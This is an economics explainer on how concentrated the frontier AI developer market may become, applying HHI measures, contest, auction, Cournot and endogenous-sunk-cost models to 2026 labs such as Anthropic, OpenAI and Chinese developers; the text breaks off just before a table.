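# Market concentration among frontier AI developers under competition and state support

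## Who builds frontier models, and what counts as concentration

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems available at a given time. They can write software, answer questions across most fields of knowledge and carry out long tasks on a computer. Most people use them through assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Training one requires a very large number of specialised chips and costs more each year, and only a small group of organisations, nearly all of them American or Chinese, tries to build them.

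Some people expect only one or two of these organisations to last, some expect a handful, and some think there is room for many. Others expect governments to decide the number, because a government can keep a developer in business that would otherwise fail. The number matters for safety as well as for prices. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warns that the US government could lose its hold over a provider that had become too big to fail. The paper also warns that having many developers makes it harder to control who gets powerful AI and to agree on safety practices.

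### The model market and its neighbours

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Training these models distinguishes it from its suppliers and most of its customers. CNAS divides the industry into three layers, which are infrastructure, foundation models and applications. Infrastructure covers the chips, the data centres that house them and the cloud platforms that rent them out. Foundation models are large models that can serve many purposes, and they run on that infrastructure. Applications are the products that companies build on the models. For example, Nvidia mainly sells chips, CoreWeave rents out computing power and Cognition sells a coding tool.

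Each layer is a separate market and can be more or less concentrated than the others, but the same companies operate in several of them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) explains that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Those cloud companies also resell the finished models to businesses, according to City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up*. The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion* puts Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue at 20 percent through 2030, and Anthropic has revenue-sharing deals with Amazon and Google. Google therefore competes with Anthropic, rents it computing power and earns money from its sales. Corrigan (2025), in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, names four chokepoints where large incumbents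 can squeeze smaller rivals, only one of which is in the model market itself: computing power, data, access to models, and distribution.

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, further complicate the question of what counts as concentration, because customers may pay a company with no connection to the developer to run them. 张, in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*, reports an estimate by Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI trends, that only about 8 percent of what customers spend on DeepSeek's models reaches DeepSeek.

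### The developers in December 2026

Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) counts an organisation as a frontier developer if it is among those with the most computing power, or if it has less but still competes globally on capability, as the leading Chinese labs do. Five American developers had the most computing power in 2025 and 2026. In a separate study of job advertisements, Epoch AI named six Chinese companies as among the most notable, which brings the total to eleven.

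| Developer | Country | Models | Owner or main backers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | US | GPT | Private investors, with Microsoft as a long-standing partner |
| Anthropic | US | Claude | Stock-market investors; Amazon and Google are partners |
| Google DeepMind | US | Gemini | Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | US | Muse | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | US | Grok | SpaceX |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen | Listed e-commerce and cloud company |
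| ByteDance | China | Doubao | Privately held internet company |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek | Began with money from its founder's hedge fund, High-Flyer |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi | Private investors |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | China | GLM | Stock-market investors |
| MiniMax | China | MiniMax | Stock-market investors |

Five of the eleven developers (Google DeepMind, Meta's lab, SpaceXAI, Alibaba and ByteDance) belong to companies with large incomes from other businesses. The other six depend on money from customers and investors. The Chinese state also backs some developers. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, reporting an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, lists Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai as beneficiaries of state money that includes an $8 billion fund.

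Control of Anthropic is separate from its ownership, so a list of shareholders would be a poor guide to who decides how fast the company moves. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, gives a company run by its co-founders 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. A trust whose members have no financial stake elects the majority of the board.

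Which developers belong among the eleven is a matter of judgement, and Epoch AI acknowledges that its database of companies near the frontier has no formal selection criteria. People also use the term "frontier developer" loosely. When Anthropic floated in November 2026, a Reuters story carried by Prothom Alo, *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion*, called it the first major frontier developer to do so. Two months earlier, Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* had classed Z.ai and MiniMax, both already listed, as frontier labs. Interconnects, a newsletter that follows open models, counts just four substantive providers of closed models, which customers can reach only through the developer's own service or its partners.

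Most of the dispute is about how far behind a developer can be and still count as "near" the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, while *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of eight to ten months on tests whose questions are not public. Anyone who trusts the longer estimate could reasonably remove several Chinese developers from the table.

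Other companies might also count as frontier developers. Fortune (2026) reported that, at one point in July 2026, Tencent had one of the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many models. Meituan, a food-delivery company, said it had trained a very large model entirely on Chinese chips. In the United States, Nvidia and the startup Thinking Machines make two of the few large open-weight models from outside China. Mistral, the best-known European developer, is on neither of Epoch AI's lists.

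### Three ways to measure concentration

The simplest measure of concentration is the number of firms. It gives a company with half the market the same weight as one with half a percent, so it changes only when a firm enters or leaves.

Analysts often add up the shares of the largest firms instead. Anthropic and OpenAI took 89 percent of the revenue of 34 leading AI startups, according to The Decoder, citing The Information. That share depends heavily on which firms are counted. The 34 include application makers, which are in a different market, and leave out Google and Meta, which are not startups. A combined share also doesn't show how the leaders divide it, since 89 percent could mean 45 and 44 or 80 and 9.

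The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI, takes in every firm and its size. To calculate it, square each firm's market share in percent and add up the results. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000. Four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent score

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000.

An HHI of 3,000 is easier to interpret as an equivalent number of equal-sized firms. If *n* firms are all the same size, each has a share of 100/*n* percent, and the HHI is *n* × (100/*n*)², or 10,000/*n*. Setting that equal to 3,000 gives *n* = 3.3, so the four unequal firms are as concentrated as 3.3 equal ones. Because shares are squared, the largest firm contributes more than half of the score with only 40 percent of the market. If it bought the smallest firm, the shares would be 50, 30 and 20 percent, the HHI would rise to 3,800, and the equivalent number of equal firms would drop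 to 2.6.

All three measures need a definition of "share", and for frontier developers the choice changes the ranking.

Anthropic leads in revenue. Its annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) reached $81 billion at the end of October 2026, up from $71 billion a month before, according to Prothom Alo. OpenAI's was about $50 billion in September. The six Chinese developers earn far less from AI. China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026) cites Rhodium Group estimates ranging from $4 billion for ByteDance to $500 million for DeepSeek.

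OpenAI probably has the most computing power. Epoch AI measures capacity in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip, and its central estimates for December 2025 were 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.00 million for Meta's lab and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI. The uncertainty ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that Google DeepMind could easily be ahead. The figures are also a year old, and OpenAI planned to roughly triple its spending on computing during 2026.

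OpenAI has around a billion users, far more than Anthropic, which gets about 80 percent of its revenue from businesses. A developer can have many users but relatively little revenue. ByteDance's Doubao has about 380 million monthly users, according to 张, but ByteDance's estimated AI revenue is less than a tenth of OpenAI's. That estimate mainly covers sales of access to ByteDance's models.

Anthropic again leads on capability. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, which reports work by the engineer Sebastian Raschka, gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 the top score of 368 on one fixed index on December 3, 2026. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Its developer, Moonshot, has about $1 billion in annualised revenue, roughly one-seventieth of Anthropic's September figure.

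The HHI varies just as much with the choice of measure. If the five American developers are treated as the whole market, Epoch AI's computing estimates give an HHI of about 2,220, equivalent to 4.5 equal firms. The September revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI, combined with Rhodium Group's figures for the six Chinese developers, gives about 4,380, or 2.3 equal firms, which better supports the claim that the industry is already a duopoly.

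The revenue figure is somewhat unreliable, though, because it leaves out Google, Meta and SpaceX, whose income from models is hard to separate from the rest of their business. If Google earned as much from its models as OpenAI does (a guess to show the effect), the HHI would fall to about 3,060, or 3.3 equal firms. The published numbers are also uncertain. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, first reported that OpenAI's revenue was $50 billion, not the roughly $70 billion in earlier reports. According to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap*, investors had arrived at the higher figure by applying Anthropic's accounting method to OpenAI, which calculates revenue differently. Before the correction, the two companies looked about equal in size.

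Volume of use gives yet another ranking. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported that eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 were open-weight, and seven of those eight were Chinese. Yet closed providers took 96 percent of the revenue there between May and September 2025. The two periods differ, and OpenRouter is only one marketplace, but cheap models can account for much of the use while expensive ones bring in most of the revenue.

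### Entrants, survivors and winners

Forecasts of the number of firms often mix up how many developers enter the market, how many survive in it and how many earn large profits. These numbers can differ greatly, and evidence about one is of little use for estimating the others.

Entry depends on whether a newcomer can get chips, staff and capital. Corrigan wants AI markets to be "contestable", meaning that firms can enter and leave them fairly easily. Meituan's model is evidence that entry was still possible in 2026, at least for a rich company from another industry, but not that Meituan will still be training large models in 2030.

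A developer can survive without covering its costs from customers, as long as it has another source of money. DeepSeek had a reported valuation of $74 billion in September 2026 on annualised revenue of about $500 million, and Google and Meta can fund models from advertising. Losses alone therefore do not show that a developer is about to leave the market.

Large profits are rarer still. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* reports an adjusted operating margin of 11 percent for Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026, its second adjusted profit in a row. The adjusted figure leaves out some costs, and the company still reported an operating loss. So even the developer with the most revenue has only begun to show a profit, and only on a generous definition. An industry where ten firms survived for years without any earning large profits would have the same firm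 count as one with a single very profitable firm and nine that barely broke even.

Governments can change all three numbers. State support is anything a government does that lowers a developer's costs or raises its income: grants, cheap computing power, contracts, loans, purchases of shares, or protection from rivals. Some of it reaches developers only through their suppliers. TVN24's *Chińskiej AI przybywa klientów ale to Amerykanie pokazują jak tą technologię komercjalizować* cites a Rhodium Group estimate that more than 60 percent of the capital invested in Chinese AI chips and servers came from state-linked sources. Rhodium Group expects state-led investment to stay focused on chips rather than on frontier labs. This investment may help every Chinese developer a little without the government choosing among them.

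Survivors and winners also differ in what they can afford to spend on safety. Safety investment is the money, staff, computing power or time that a developer puts into reducing harm from its models instead of into capability or sales. It includes research on controlling models, testing before release, filters against misuse, protection of the model from theft, monitoring after release, and delay. Delay can be the most expensive of these. OpenAI cancelled the planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 after the model failed to meet safety standards, Business Today reported. At the time, OpenAI trailed Anthropic in revenue and was preparing to sell shares. A developer with only a few months of cash left would have found the same decision much harder.

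## The case that one or two firms will remain

Most arguments that the industry will shrink to one or two developers start from the gap between the very high cost of training a frontier model and the very low cost of answering one more question with it. The economists Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, divide a developer's costs into the large fixed cost of training a general model, a smaller fixed cost of adapting it to each field, and the low cost of running it for customers. A developer with more customers can spread the training cost across them, which gives it economies of scale. It also has economies of scope, because the same model can plan a holiday, check code and give health advice, so the developer doesn't have to train a separate model for each.

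Spending on computing power to train frontier systems also roughly tripled every year for 15 years. Korinek and Vipra calculate that if that trend simply continued, models would cost trillions of dollars by the end of the decade. At that rate, a market of fixed size could support fewer developers each year, but the market is growing too, and they consider it unclear whether costs or expected profits will rise faster.

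### Natural monopoly

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two or more can, such as a town's water supply. Before ChatGPT came out, the legal scholar Narechania (2022) concluded in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* that some AI applications may be natural monopolies, particularly where development and computing costs are very high and network effects are strong, meaning that each user gets more from the product as others join.

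The formal test is whether costs are subadditive. If C(Q) is what it costs a single firm to produce a quantity Q, costs are subadditive when

C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

for every way of splitting the quantity between two firms. Suppose that training a model costs $10 billion and serving the whole market costs another $20 billion. One developer spends $30 billion. Two developers that share the market each pay for training, so together they spend $40 billion. Frontier models pass this test easily, unless the cost of serving each customer climbs steeply as a firm grows, for example because it has run out of chips.

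The test identifies the cheapest arrangement, which a market may not produce. Price competition could lead a market to it. If two labs sell interchangeable models, each can win the other's customers by charging slightly less, and the price falls until it just covers the cost of running the model. Economists call this Bertrand competition. Neither lab then recovers what it spent on training, so one of them leaves, or the second never enters. Korinek and Vipra thought the industry was close to this state in 2024, when leading labs' prices barely covered their running costs. Anthropic's adjusted operating profit in 2026 is hard to reconcile with price competition that severe.

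Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, object that training is expensive in absolute terms but not relative to demand, which is the comparison that matters. Their example is a market with $1 billion in training costs, $5 billion in running costs and more than $10 billion in revenue. A second training run would add about 17 percent to total costs, and customers might willingly pay that for a choice of supplier. The example understates the cost of duplicating training because it counts only one run, and a developer soon has to pay for the next. Korinek and Vipra also point out that published estimates usually leave out the trial runs before the final one. Still, Goldstein and Salib are right that a market can pass the subadditivity test and have room for several firms.

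The economists who first made the natural-monopoly argument have become more cautious about it. In 2023, when GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model, Vipra and Korinek (2023) wrote in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* that the most capable models would have "a tendency towards natural monopoly". By November 2024, 16 labs had surpassed the original GPT-4, and the two economists wrote only that economies of scale and scope may push the market towards greater concentration. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, describe an oligopoly, in which a few dominant firms control the technology beneath AI applications.

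### Tipping and the feedback loop

With high fixed costs alone, the number of developers could decline slowly. Korinek and Vipra also worry that the market could suddenly "tip" towards a single firm. They compare this to the digital platforms of the early 2000s. Many platforms entered in the hope of monopoly profits and competed for years at a heavy loss, until the losses became unsustainable and one or a few survivors began to earn those profits.

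Four forces tipped the platform markets: economies of scale and scope, network effects, user data, and users' reluctance to switch. Network effects are much weaker in AI, because ChatGPT works about as well for one person whether or not their friends use it. User data can improve a model, but Korinek and Vipra do not think it is the main source of better quality. Goldstein and Salib go further, arguing that developers now make progress mainly by building virtual environments in which a model practises hard problems and checks its answers, which doesn't require a billion users. Scale and user inertia are therefore the stronger parts of the comparison with platforms.

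AI also has a force toward concentration that platforms lacked. Developers use their own models to write code and do research, so a lab with a better model can build the next one faster. Korinek and Vipra call this the intelligence feedback loop. More than a quarter of Google's new code already came from AI in 2024. If the loop is strong, a small lead could grow until no rival can catch up. The extreme case would be a model that could improve itself without human help. Korinek and Vipra add that this depends on the difficulty of further progress not rising too fast.

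The loop, in which a better model helps a lab improve faster, can widen the leader's advantage in capability without lengthening its lead in time. Suppose two labs follow exactly the same path, with the second six months behind, and each improves at a rate that depends on how good its own model already is. The second lab reaches every milestone six months after the first, however strong the loop. If some measure of useful output doubles every year, a six-month lead makes the first lab about 1.4 times as productive as the second. If the loop shortens the doubling time to three months, the same lead makes it four times as productive. To lengthen its lead in months, the first lab has to use its better model to gain something else that its rival lacks, such as more revenue and more chips.

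### How many rivals a tournament can hold

Developers also race each other, and economists have separate models for races, called tournaments or contests. Rivals in a tournament spend resources they cannot recover, and their reward depends on rank. The prize is what the winner gains over the losers. Konrad's 2007 survey, *Strategy in contests*, includes research and development among its examples, along with elections, lawsuits and wars.

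The simplest version is the Tullock contest, named after the economist Gordon Tullock, in which a lab's chance of winning equals its share of everything the rivals spend. Let V be the prize, x one lab's spending and Y the combined spending of the others. Before any cost of entering, the lab expects to earn

V × x/(x + Y) − x.

It keeps spending until one more dollar adds exactly one dollar of expected prize, which happens when V × Y/(x + Y)² = 1. With n equal rivals, Y is (n − 1)x, so each lab spends V(n − 1)/n². It wins with probability 1/n and therefore earns

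V/n − V(n − 1)/n² = V/n².

Now add an entry cost F, which might be the minimum spending on chips and staff that a lab needs before it can compete at all. Labs enter as long as V/n² is at least F, so the free-entry number is

n = √(V/F), rounded down.

If the prize is 100 and entry costs 4, five labs enter. Each spends 16 on the race for a one-in-five chance of winning, which leaves it with 4 on average, just enough to cover entry. A sixth lab would cut each lab's average earnings to 2.8, less than the cost of entry. Together, the five labs spend 80 on racing and 20 on entering, which equals the whole prize.

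Because of the square root, entry has to become four times as expensive to halve the number of labs. Only two labs enter if the prize is between four and nine times the entry cost, and only one if the prize is smaller than that. The number of labs also depends on the question that Korinek and Vipra leave open. If the entry cost and the prize both triple every year, the number of labs stays at five. If the entry cost triples while the prize only doubles, then after three years the prize is 800, the entry cost is 108, and there is room for two labs.

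For eleven equal developers to enter, the prize would have to be worth at least 121 times the cost of entry. The eleven actual developers are far from equal, but the figure gives some idea of how optimistic their backers must be, or how much income they expect without winning. The backers may be too optimistic. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (2025) models a contest in which each player overrates its own chances. With enough players and enough overconfidence, they jointly spend more than the prize is worth. A market that can support only two or three developers could therefore still have eleven in 2026.

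Labs also differ in how efficiently they turn money into progress. A lab's unit cost is what it pays for one unit of effective effort. If two labs with a unit cost of 1 already compete for a prize worth V, their combined effort is V/2. A third lab's first unit of effort would add V/(V/2) = 2 to its expected winnings, whatever the size of the prize, so it competes only if its own unit cost is below 2. A lab that pays more than twice as much as its rivals, perhaps because it cannot buy the best chips, does better by staying out, although a subsidy could bring it in.

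An entry cost makes the condition stricter. A third lab with a unit cost of 1.5 would make 14 percent of the total effort and earn about 2 from a prize of 100, so an entry cost of 4 would keep it out. More rivals also make the condition stricter. Against four labs that each have a unit cost of 1, a fifth lab's unit cost has to be below 1.33.

The feedback loop hurts laggards most by lowering the unit cost at which a third lab has to leave the market. If better models halve the two leaders' unit costs from 1 to 0.5, this limit falls from 2 to 1. A third lab with a unit cost of 1, the same as the leaders had before, then has to leave even though its own costs have not risen.

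### When a small lead decides everything

A lab that spends little still has a small chance of winning a Tullock contest, but in an all-pay auction the highest spender is certain to win and everyone else loses what they spent. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996), in *The all-pay auction with complete information*, worked out all the equilibria of this auction, meaning the combinations of strategies in which no player would gain by changing only their own. When the players all know each other's strength and no two of the top three are equally strong, only the strongest two compete. Arye Hillman and John Riley had found this result earlier.

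For example, suppose the prize is worth 100 to lab A, 80 to lab B and 79 to lab C. The values can differ because the labs would earn different amounts from winning or because some are more efficient. Lab A picks a level of spending at random between 0 and 80, since a rival could narrowly outspend any predictable amount. Lab B spends nothing a fifth of the time and otherwise picks at random from the same range. Lab A expects to gain 20 and lab B to break even. If lab C spends 60, it outspends A 75 percent of the time and B 80 percent of the time, so it beats both 60 percent of the time. It then wins 47.4 on average, which is 12.6 less than it spends. Every other positive amount also loses money on average, so lab C spends nothing, even though the prize is worth almost as much to it as to B.

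The result changes if B and C are exactly equally strong, because there are then equilibria in which both compete. Baye and colleagues correct earlier writers who thought that only two contestants ever compete in such contests. But exact ties are rare, so two is still the usual prediction.

Which model fits AI depends on how much a small advantage raises a lab's chance of winning. Baye and colleagues note that the all-pay auction is a limiting case of the Tullock contest, in which a player who spends *x* wins with a probability proportional to *x*ʳ. A lab that outspends its only rival by 60 to 50 wins 55 percent of the time if *r* is 1 and 86 percent of the time if *r* is 10. As *r* rises without limit, its chance of winning approaches 100 percent.

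Korinek and Vipra report some evidence that the top AI model had only a small advantage over its rivals in November 2024. In a popular ranking based on blind comparisons by users, it had a 57.7 percent chance of beating the fourth-ranked model. That evidence is old, and it covers answers to everyday requests. A small difference in reliability could matter much more to a company that wants an agent to rewrite a large program.

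In both models the labs choose their spending once. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (1985), Christopher Harris and John Vickers instead had two rivals take turns advancing towards a finish line, paying for every step and seeing where the other stood. Such a race can be solved by working backwards from the end. A lab that can profitably finish on its next move will do so, so its rival has no reason to pay for another step. The same reasoning applies to earlier positions from which the leader is sure to reach that point first, so there too the laggard gives up immediately. The leader can then proceed at its own pace. The threat of being outrun can therefore leave only one firm in the race long before anyone has won.

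In Harris and Vickers's 1985 model, the laggard gives up because both rivals know how far away the finish line is and how much progress a dollar buys. AI developers know neither. When Harris and Vickers made progress uncertain in later work, the laggard kept going, though it tended to put in less effort than the leader. xAI fits the 1985 model poorly. According to Korinek and Vipra, it had a model in the top three within 17 months of its founding in 2023, although several rivals had years of experience.

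### More prizes and more rounds

Another result seems to favour two firms, but it concerns what a sponsor would want. In *Auctioning Entry into Tournaments* (1999), Richard Fullerton and Preston McAfee studied research competitions in which a sponsor offers a prize for the best invention, and found that the sponsor often does best with only two contestants. The Tullock formulas show why if, for example, the sponsor wants 80 units of research and entry costs each lab 4. With five labs, the sponsor has to offer a prize of 100. With two, the prize has to be 160 because each lab faces less competition. Each lab would then make a profit of 36, but the sponsor can recover this by charging for entry, which reduces its net cost to 160 − 72 = 88. The saving of 12 equals the entry costs of the three labs that no longer take part.

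This argument is not a forecast, because no one organizes the competition among AI developers or sells entry to it. A government that paid for most frontier development might use the same reasoning to fund only two labs, if it could tell in advance which two were the best. Fullerton and McAfee treated identifying the best contestants as a serious problem and designed an auction to solve it.

The number of prizes matters at least as much as the number of contestants, and all the models so far have had only one prize. *The Role of the Second Prize in All-Pay Auctions* summarises the result that with *k* identical prizes, the *k* strongest players expect to gain. With two prizes and the same three labs as before, A expects to gain 21 and B to gain 1. Lab C still only breaks even, but it now competes. In AI, a second prize could be a group of customers who want an alternative to the leader, or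 a national market that the leader cannot enter.

Repeated rounds can also keep more firms in the market. Suppose labs pay the entry cost once, then compete for a new prize with each generation of models. Over four rounds, with no advantage carried from one to the next, each lab earns 4V/n² before the entry cost, where V is the prize in each round and n is the number of labs. With a prize of 100 and an entry cost of 4, the number of labs that can enter without losing money doubles from five to ten. Smaller prizes along the way also help. Konrad and Kovenock (2009), in *Multi-battle contests*, studied a race of separate battles, each with its own reward, and found that even a large lead did not fully discourage the player who was behind.

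If the winner of each round enters the next with lower costs, the first few rounds can settle all the later ones. The feedback loop would give the winner this advantage. The same sequence of model releases could therefore leave ten labs in business or only two, depending on how much of a lead survives from one generation to the next.

### Whether being first pays for long

The industry's early history is evidence against a lasting reward for taking the lead. According to *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), OpenAI's models accounted for 69 percent of spending on generative AI in 2023, including spending through Microsoft. Google had 7 percent, and Anthropic was too small to list separately. OpenAI also had the best model, the best-known product and a rich partner, which under the theory should have helped it stay ahead. By the autumn of 2026,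 Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in revenue. Goldstein and Salib count four developers with a plausible claim to the world's best model at some point in the previous two to three years.

They also explain why leads might stay short. Performance improves slowly as computing power increases, so a follower can get close to the leader for a fraction of the cost, and better methods keep making the same performance cheaper to reach. Their main example is DeepSeek, which reported in late 2024 that it had trained a model better than the original GPT-4 for just over $5 million, compared with more than $100 million for GPT-4. They acknowledge that the $5 million excludes the research that made the cheap run possible.

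This is good evidence that a developer cannot rely on one model for years, but weaker evidence against a market with two firms, because a short lead can still be valuable. If having the best model brings in an extra $5 billion a month and the lead lasts four months, the prize is $20 billion per round. If staying in for another round costs $5 billion, the Tullock formula gives √4, or two labs. Shortening the lead to two months would cut the prize to $10 billion and leave room for only one lab, unless the losers can also earn something. A lasting reward attracts many labs, of which few survive. Fewer labs compete for a brief reward, but the losers keep their customers. The number of firms that remain therefore depends heavily on how much the labs in second and third place can earn.

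Prices would be expected to fall at this stage whether or not the market eventually narrows to one or two firms. An OECD index of language-model prices, adjusted for quality, fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence markets recent developments and competition issues* (2026). Goldstein and Salib see falling prices as a sign of healthy competition, and for now they are, but digital platforms competed just as fiercely before their markets tipped.

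The feedback loop is the strongest reason to think that future leads could last longer than past ones. It gives the leader less of an advantage while the leader sells its best model, because rivals can use that model in their own research. Korinek and Vipra suggest ensuring that outsiders get quick access to the leading companies' best tools, and ordinary sales already provide some of that access. A developer that kept its strongest model for its own researchers would lose revenue, but its rivals could no longer use the model to speed up their work.

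## The case that a handful of firms will remain

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that he expects AI to have about as many players as cloud computing, which he put at "three, maybe four". He argued that network effects produce monopolies such as Facebook, while very high entry costs produce industries with a few firms. A newcomer trying to enter cloud computing with $100 billion, he said, would also be betting that it could match the incumbents' skills, and its arrival would reduce the profits that had attracted it.

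Amodei was describing a later stage of the industry, after training costs have levelled off. Dwarkesh Patel objected that the three leading developers were losing money. Amodei replied with a hypothetical example in which a model that cost $1 billion to train last year brings in $4 billion this year and costs $1 billion to run. The model makes a $2 billion profit, but the company loses money because it is also spending $10 billion on the next model. Anthropic has since reported two quarters of adjusted profit, which weakens Patel's objection, but training costs are still rising.

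Others in the industry have discussed smaller numbers. On the same podcast, Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, discussed the idea that two labs will soon control most of the world's computing power. He and Amodei could both be right, since other labs could survive on the rest. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, presented three possible outcomes to his staff in October without predicting one, according to Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar con* (2026). One was an international watchdog like the one for nuclear energy, and another was a merger of the leading labs. In the third, which he called terrible, one developer builds a self-improving system first and cuts its rivals off from chips. Of these outcomes, only the watchdog could allow a handful of competing developers to last.

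### Firms that choose how much to sell

Amodei mentioned the Cournot equilibrium, from a model Antoine Augustin Cournot published in 1838, to explain why a few firms could stay profitable. In the model, each firm decides how much to produce, and the price then adjusts until buyers take everything the firms produce. The model suits AI fairly well because developers have to order computing power long before they know how much of it customers will want.

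Suppose the highest price any buyer would pay is *a*, the price falls by one dollar for every extra unit sold, and each unit costs *c* to supply. A firm that sells *q* units while its rivals sell *Q* earns, before fixed costs,

q × (a − c − q − Q).

It earns the most when a − c − 2q − Q = 0. With *n* identical firms, Q is (n − 1)q, so each firm sells (a − c)/(n + 1) units. The price exceeds the unit cost by (a − c)/(n + 1) too, so each firm earns

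S/(n + 1)², where S = (a − c)².

The economist Michele Polo (2019), in *Entry games and free entry equilibria*, gives a more general version of this result. Firms enter as long as their earnings cover the fixed cost F, so the free-entry number is

n = √(S/F) − 1, rounded down.

If S is 100 and F is 4, the market has room for four firms, each earning exactly 4. A fifth would cut each firm's earnings to 2.8, below F. If F quadruples to 16, the formula gives 1.5, so only one firm can stay. If S also quadruples, to 400, there is room for four again. S grows with both the number of customers and the price they would pay. The forecast therefore depends, as in the tournament models, on whether the market grows as fast as the cost of competing in it.

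Amodei's figure of three or four firms would require S to be at least 16 times F but less than 36 times. A monopolist in this market would earn S/4, which is between four and nine times its fixed cost. Eleven firms would require S to be at least 144 times F, so a monopolist would earn at least 36 times its fixed cost.

Amodei is right that three firms competing in a Cournot market keep a margin over their running costs. But under free entry, new firms keep joining until that margin only just covers training. In another of his examples, a developer takes in $150 billion a year, spends $50 billion on serving customers and $50 billion on training, and keeps $50 billion. A profit that large would attract another developer unless something besides the expense kept it out. Amodei's forecast therefore relies heavily on his point about scarce expertise.

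Established developers can also keep others out deliberately. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) models a developer that can deter a newcomer either by keeping its own model closed enough to make entry unprofitable or by committing to a price so low that the newcomer could not recover its entry cost. Keeping the model closed is more profitable where it works, since the developer can still charge a monopoly price. The free-entry formula leaves out both methods because it assumes that all firms decide whether to enter before any of them competes.

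Even when a market has room for four firms, buyers and firms together might also be better off with fewer. Polo shows that when products are identical, free entry attracts too many firms, because each newcomer takes some of its sales from existing firms but adds another full fixed cost. In the example with S at 100 and F at 4, the combined gains of buyers and firms are 32 with four firms and 36.4 with two. The result can reverse when products differ and buyers value variety.

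### When better products cost more to develop

The Cournot formula treats the fixed cost as given, but AI developers choose how much to spend on training. Economists call such spending an endogenous sunk cost. It is sunk because a firm cannot recover it on leaving the market, and endogenous because the firm chooses the amount, spending more to make a better product. John Sutton argued in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) that markets with such costs can stay concentrated however large they become. A better product wins more revenue in a larger market, so every firm spends more on quality, which uses up money that could have supported another firm.

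Senyuta and Žigić (2012), in *Managing Spillovers*, analyze a version of Sutton's model in which quality comes from research. Firms pay a fixed cost F to enter, then choose how much to spend on quality, then compete by choosing how much to produce, as in Cournot's model. Buyers spend a total of R and choose the product with the most quality per dollar. The important number is γ, the percentage by which a firm must raise its spending on quality to get 1 percent more quality, so a high γ means that improvement is expensive.

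With N equal firms, each earns R/N² before its fixed cost and its spending on quality, K. If one firm raises its quality by 1 percent, its earnings rise by 1 percent of 2R(N − 1)²/N³, and its costs rise by 1 percent of γK. Firms keep improving their products until the two are equal, so

K = 2R(N − 1)²/(γN³).

Free entry brings in firms until R/N² equals F + K. In a very large market, F is negligible next to R. Every remaining term contains R, which cancels out and leaves

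(N − 1)²/N = γ/2.

If γ is 2.67, three firms remain, because (3 − 1)²/3 is 1.33, half of 2.67. If γ is 4.5, four remain, because (4 − 1)²/4 is 2.25, half of 4.5. For values in between, three remain, because a fourth firm would lose money. For eleven firms to remain, γ would have to be about 18.

Suppose γ is 2.67 and buyers spend $300 billion a year. Each of the three firms takes in $100 billion and spends about $33 billion on quality. If the market grows to $3 trillion, each spends about $333 billion, and a fourth firm still could not enter profitably. This is the strongest theoretical argument that a handful of firms will remain, because it holds even if training costs do not grow faster than the market.

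Market growth can reduce the number of firms. In a small market, investing in quality isn't worth the cost, and each new group of customers makes room for more firms. Ford and Stern (2011), in *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare*, find that once the market is large enough for firms to invest in quality, further growth slowly reduces the number of firms and raises prices. Buyers still benefit in their simulation, because quality rises faster than prices.

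Polo describes a simpler model in which prices are fixed and firms compete through advertising. It works like a Tullock contest with exponent *r*, except that firms win shares of the market instead of a single prize. If *r* is above 1, the number of firms in a very large market cannot exceed r/(r − 1), which is three if *r* is 1.5 and five if it is 1.25. If *r* is 1 or less, there is no limit. The number of firms is therefore also limited in this model, but only if extra spending is effective enough at winning customers.

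### What γ might be for AI

Quality in Sutton's model means what buyers would pay. Estimating γ for AI therefore requires knowing how much more customers would pay for a model that cost, say, ten times as much to develop. The table shows how strongly the number of firms depends on that amount.

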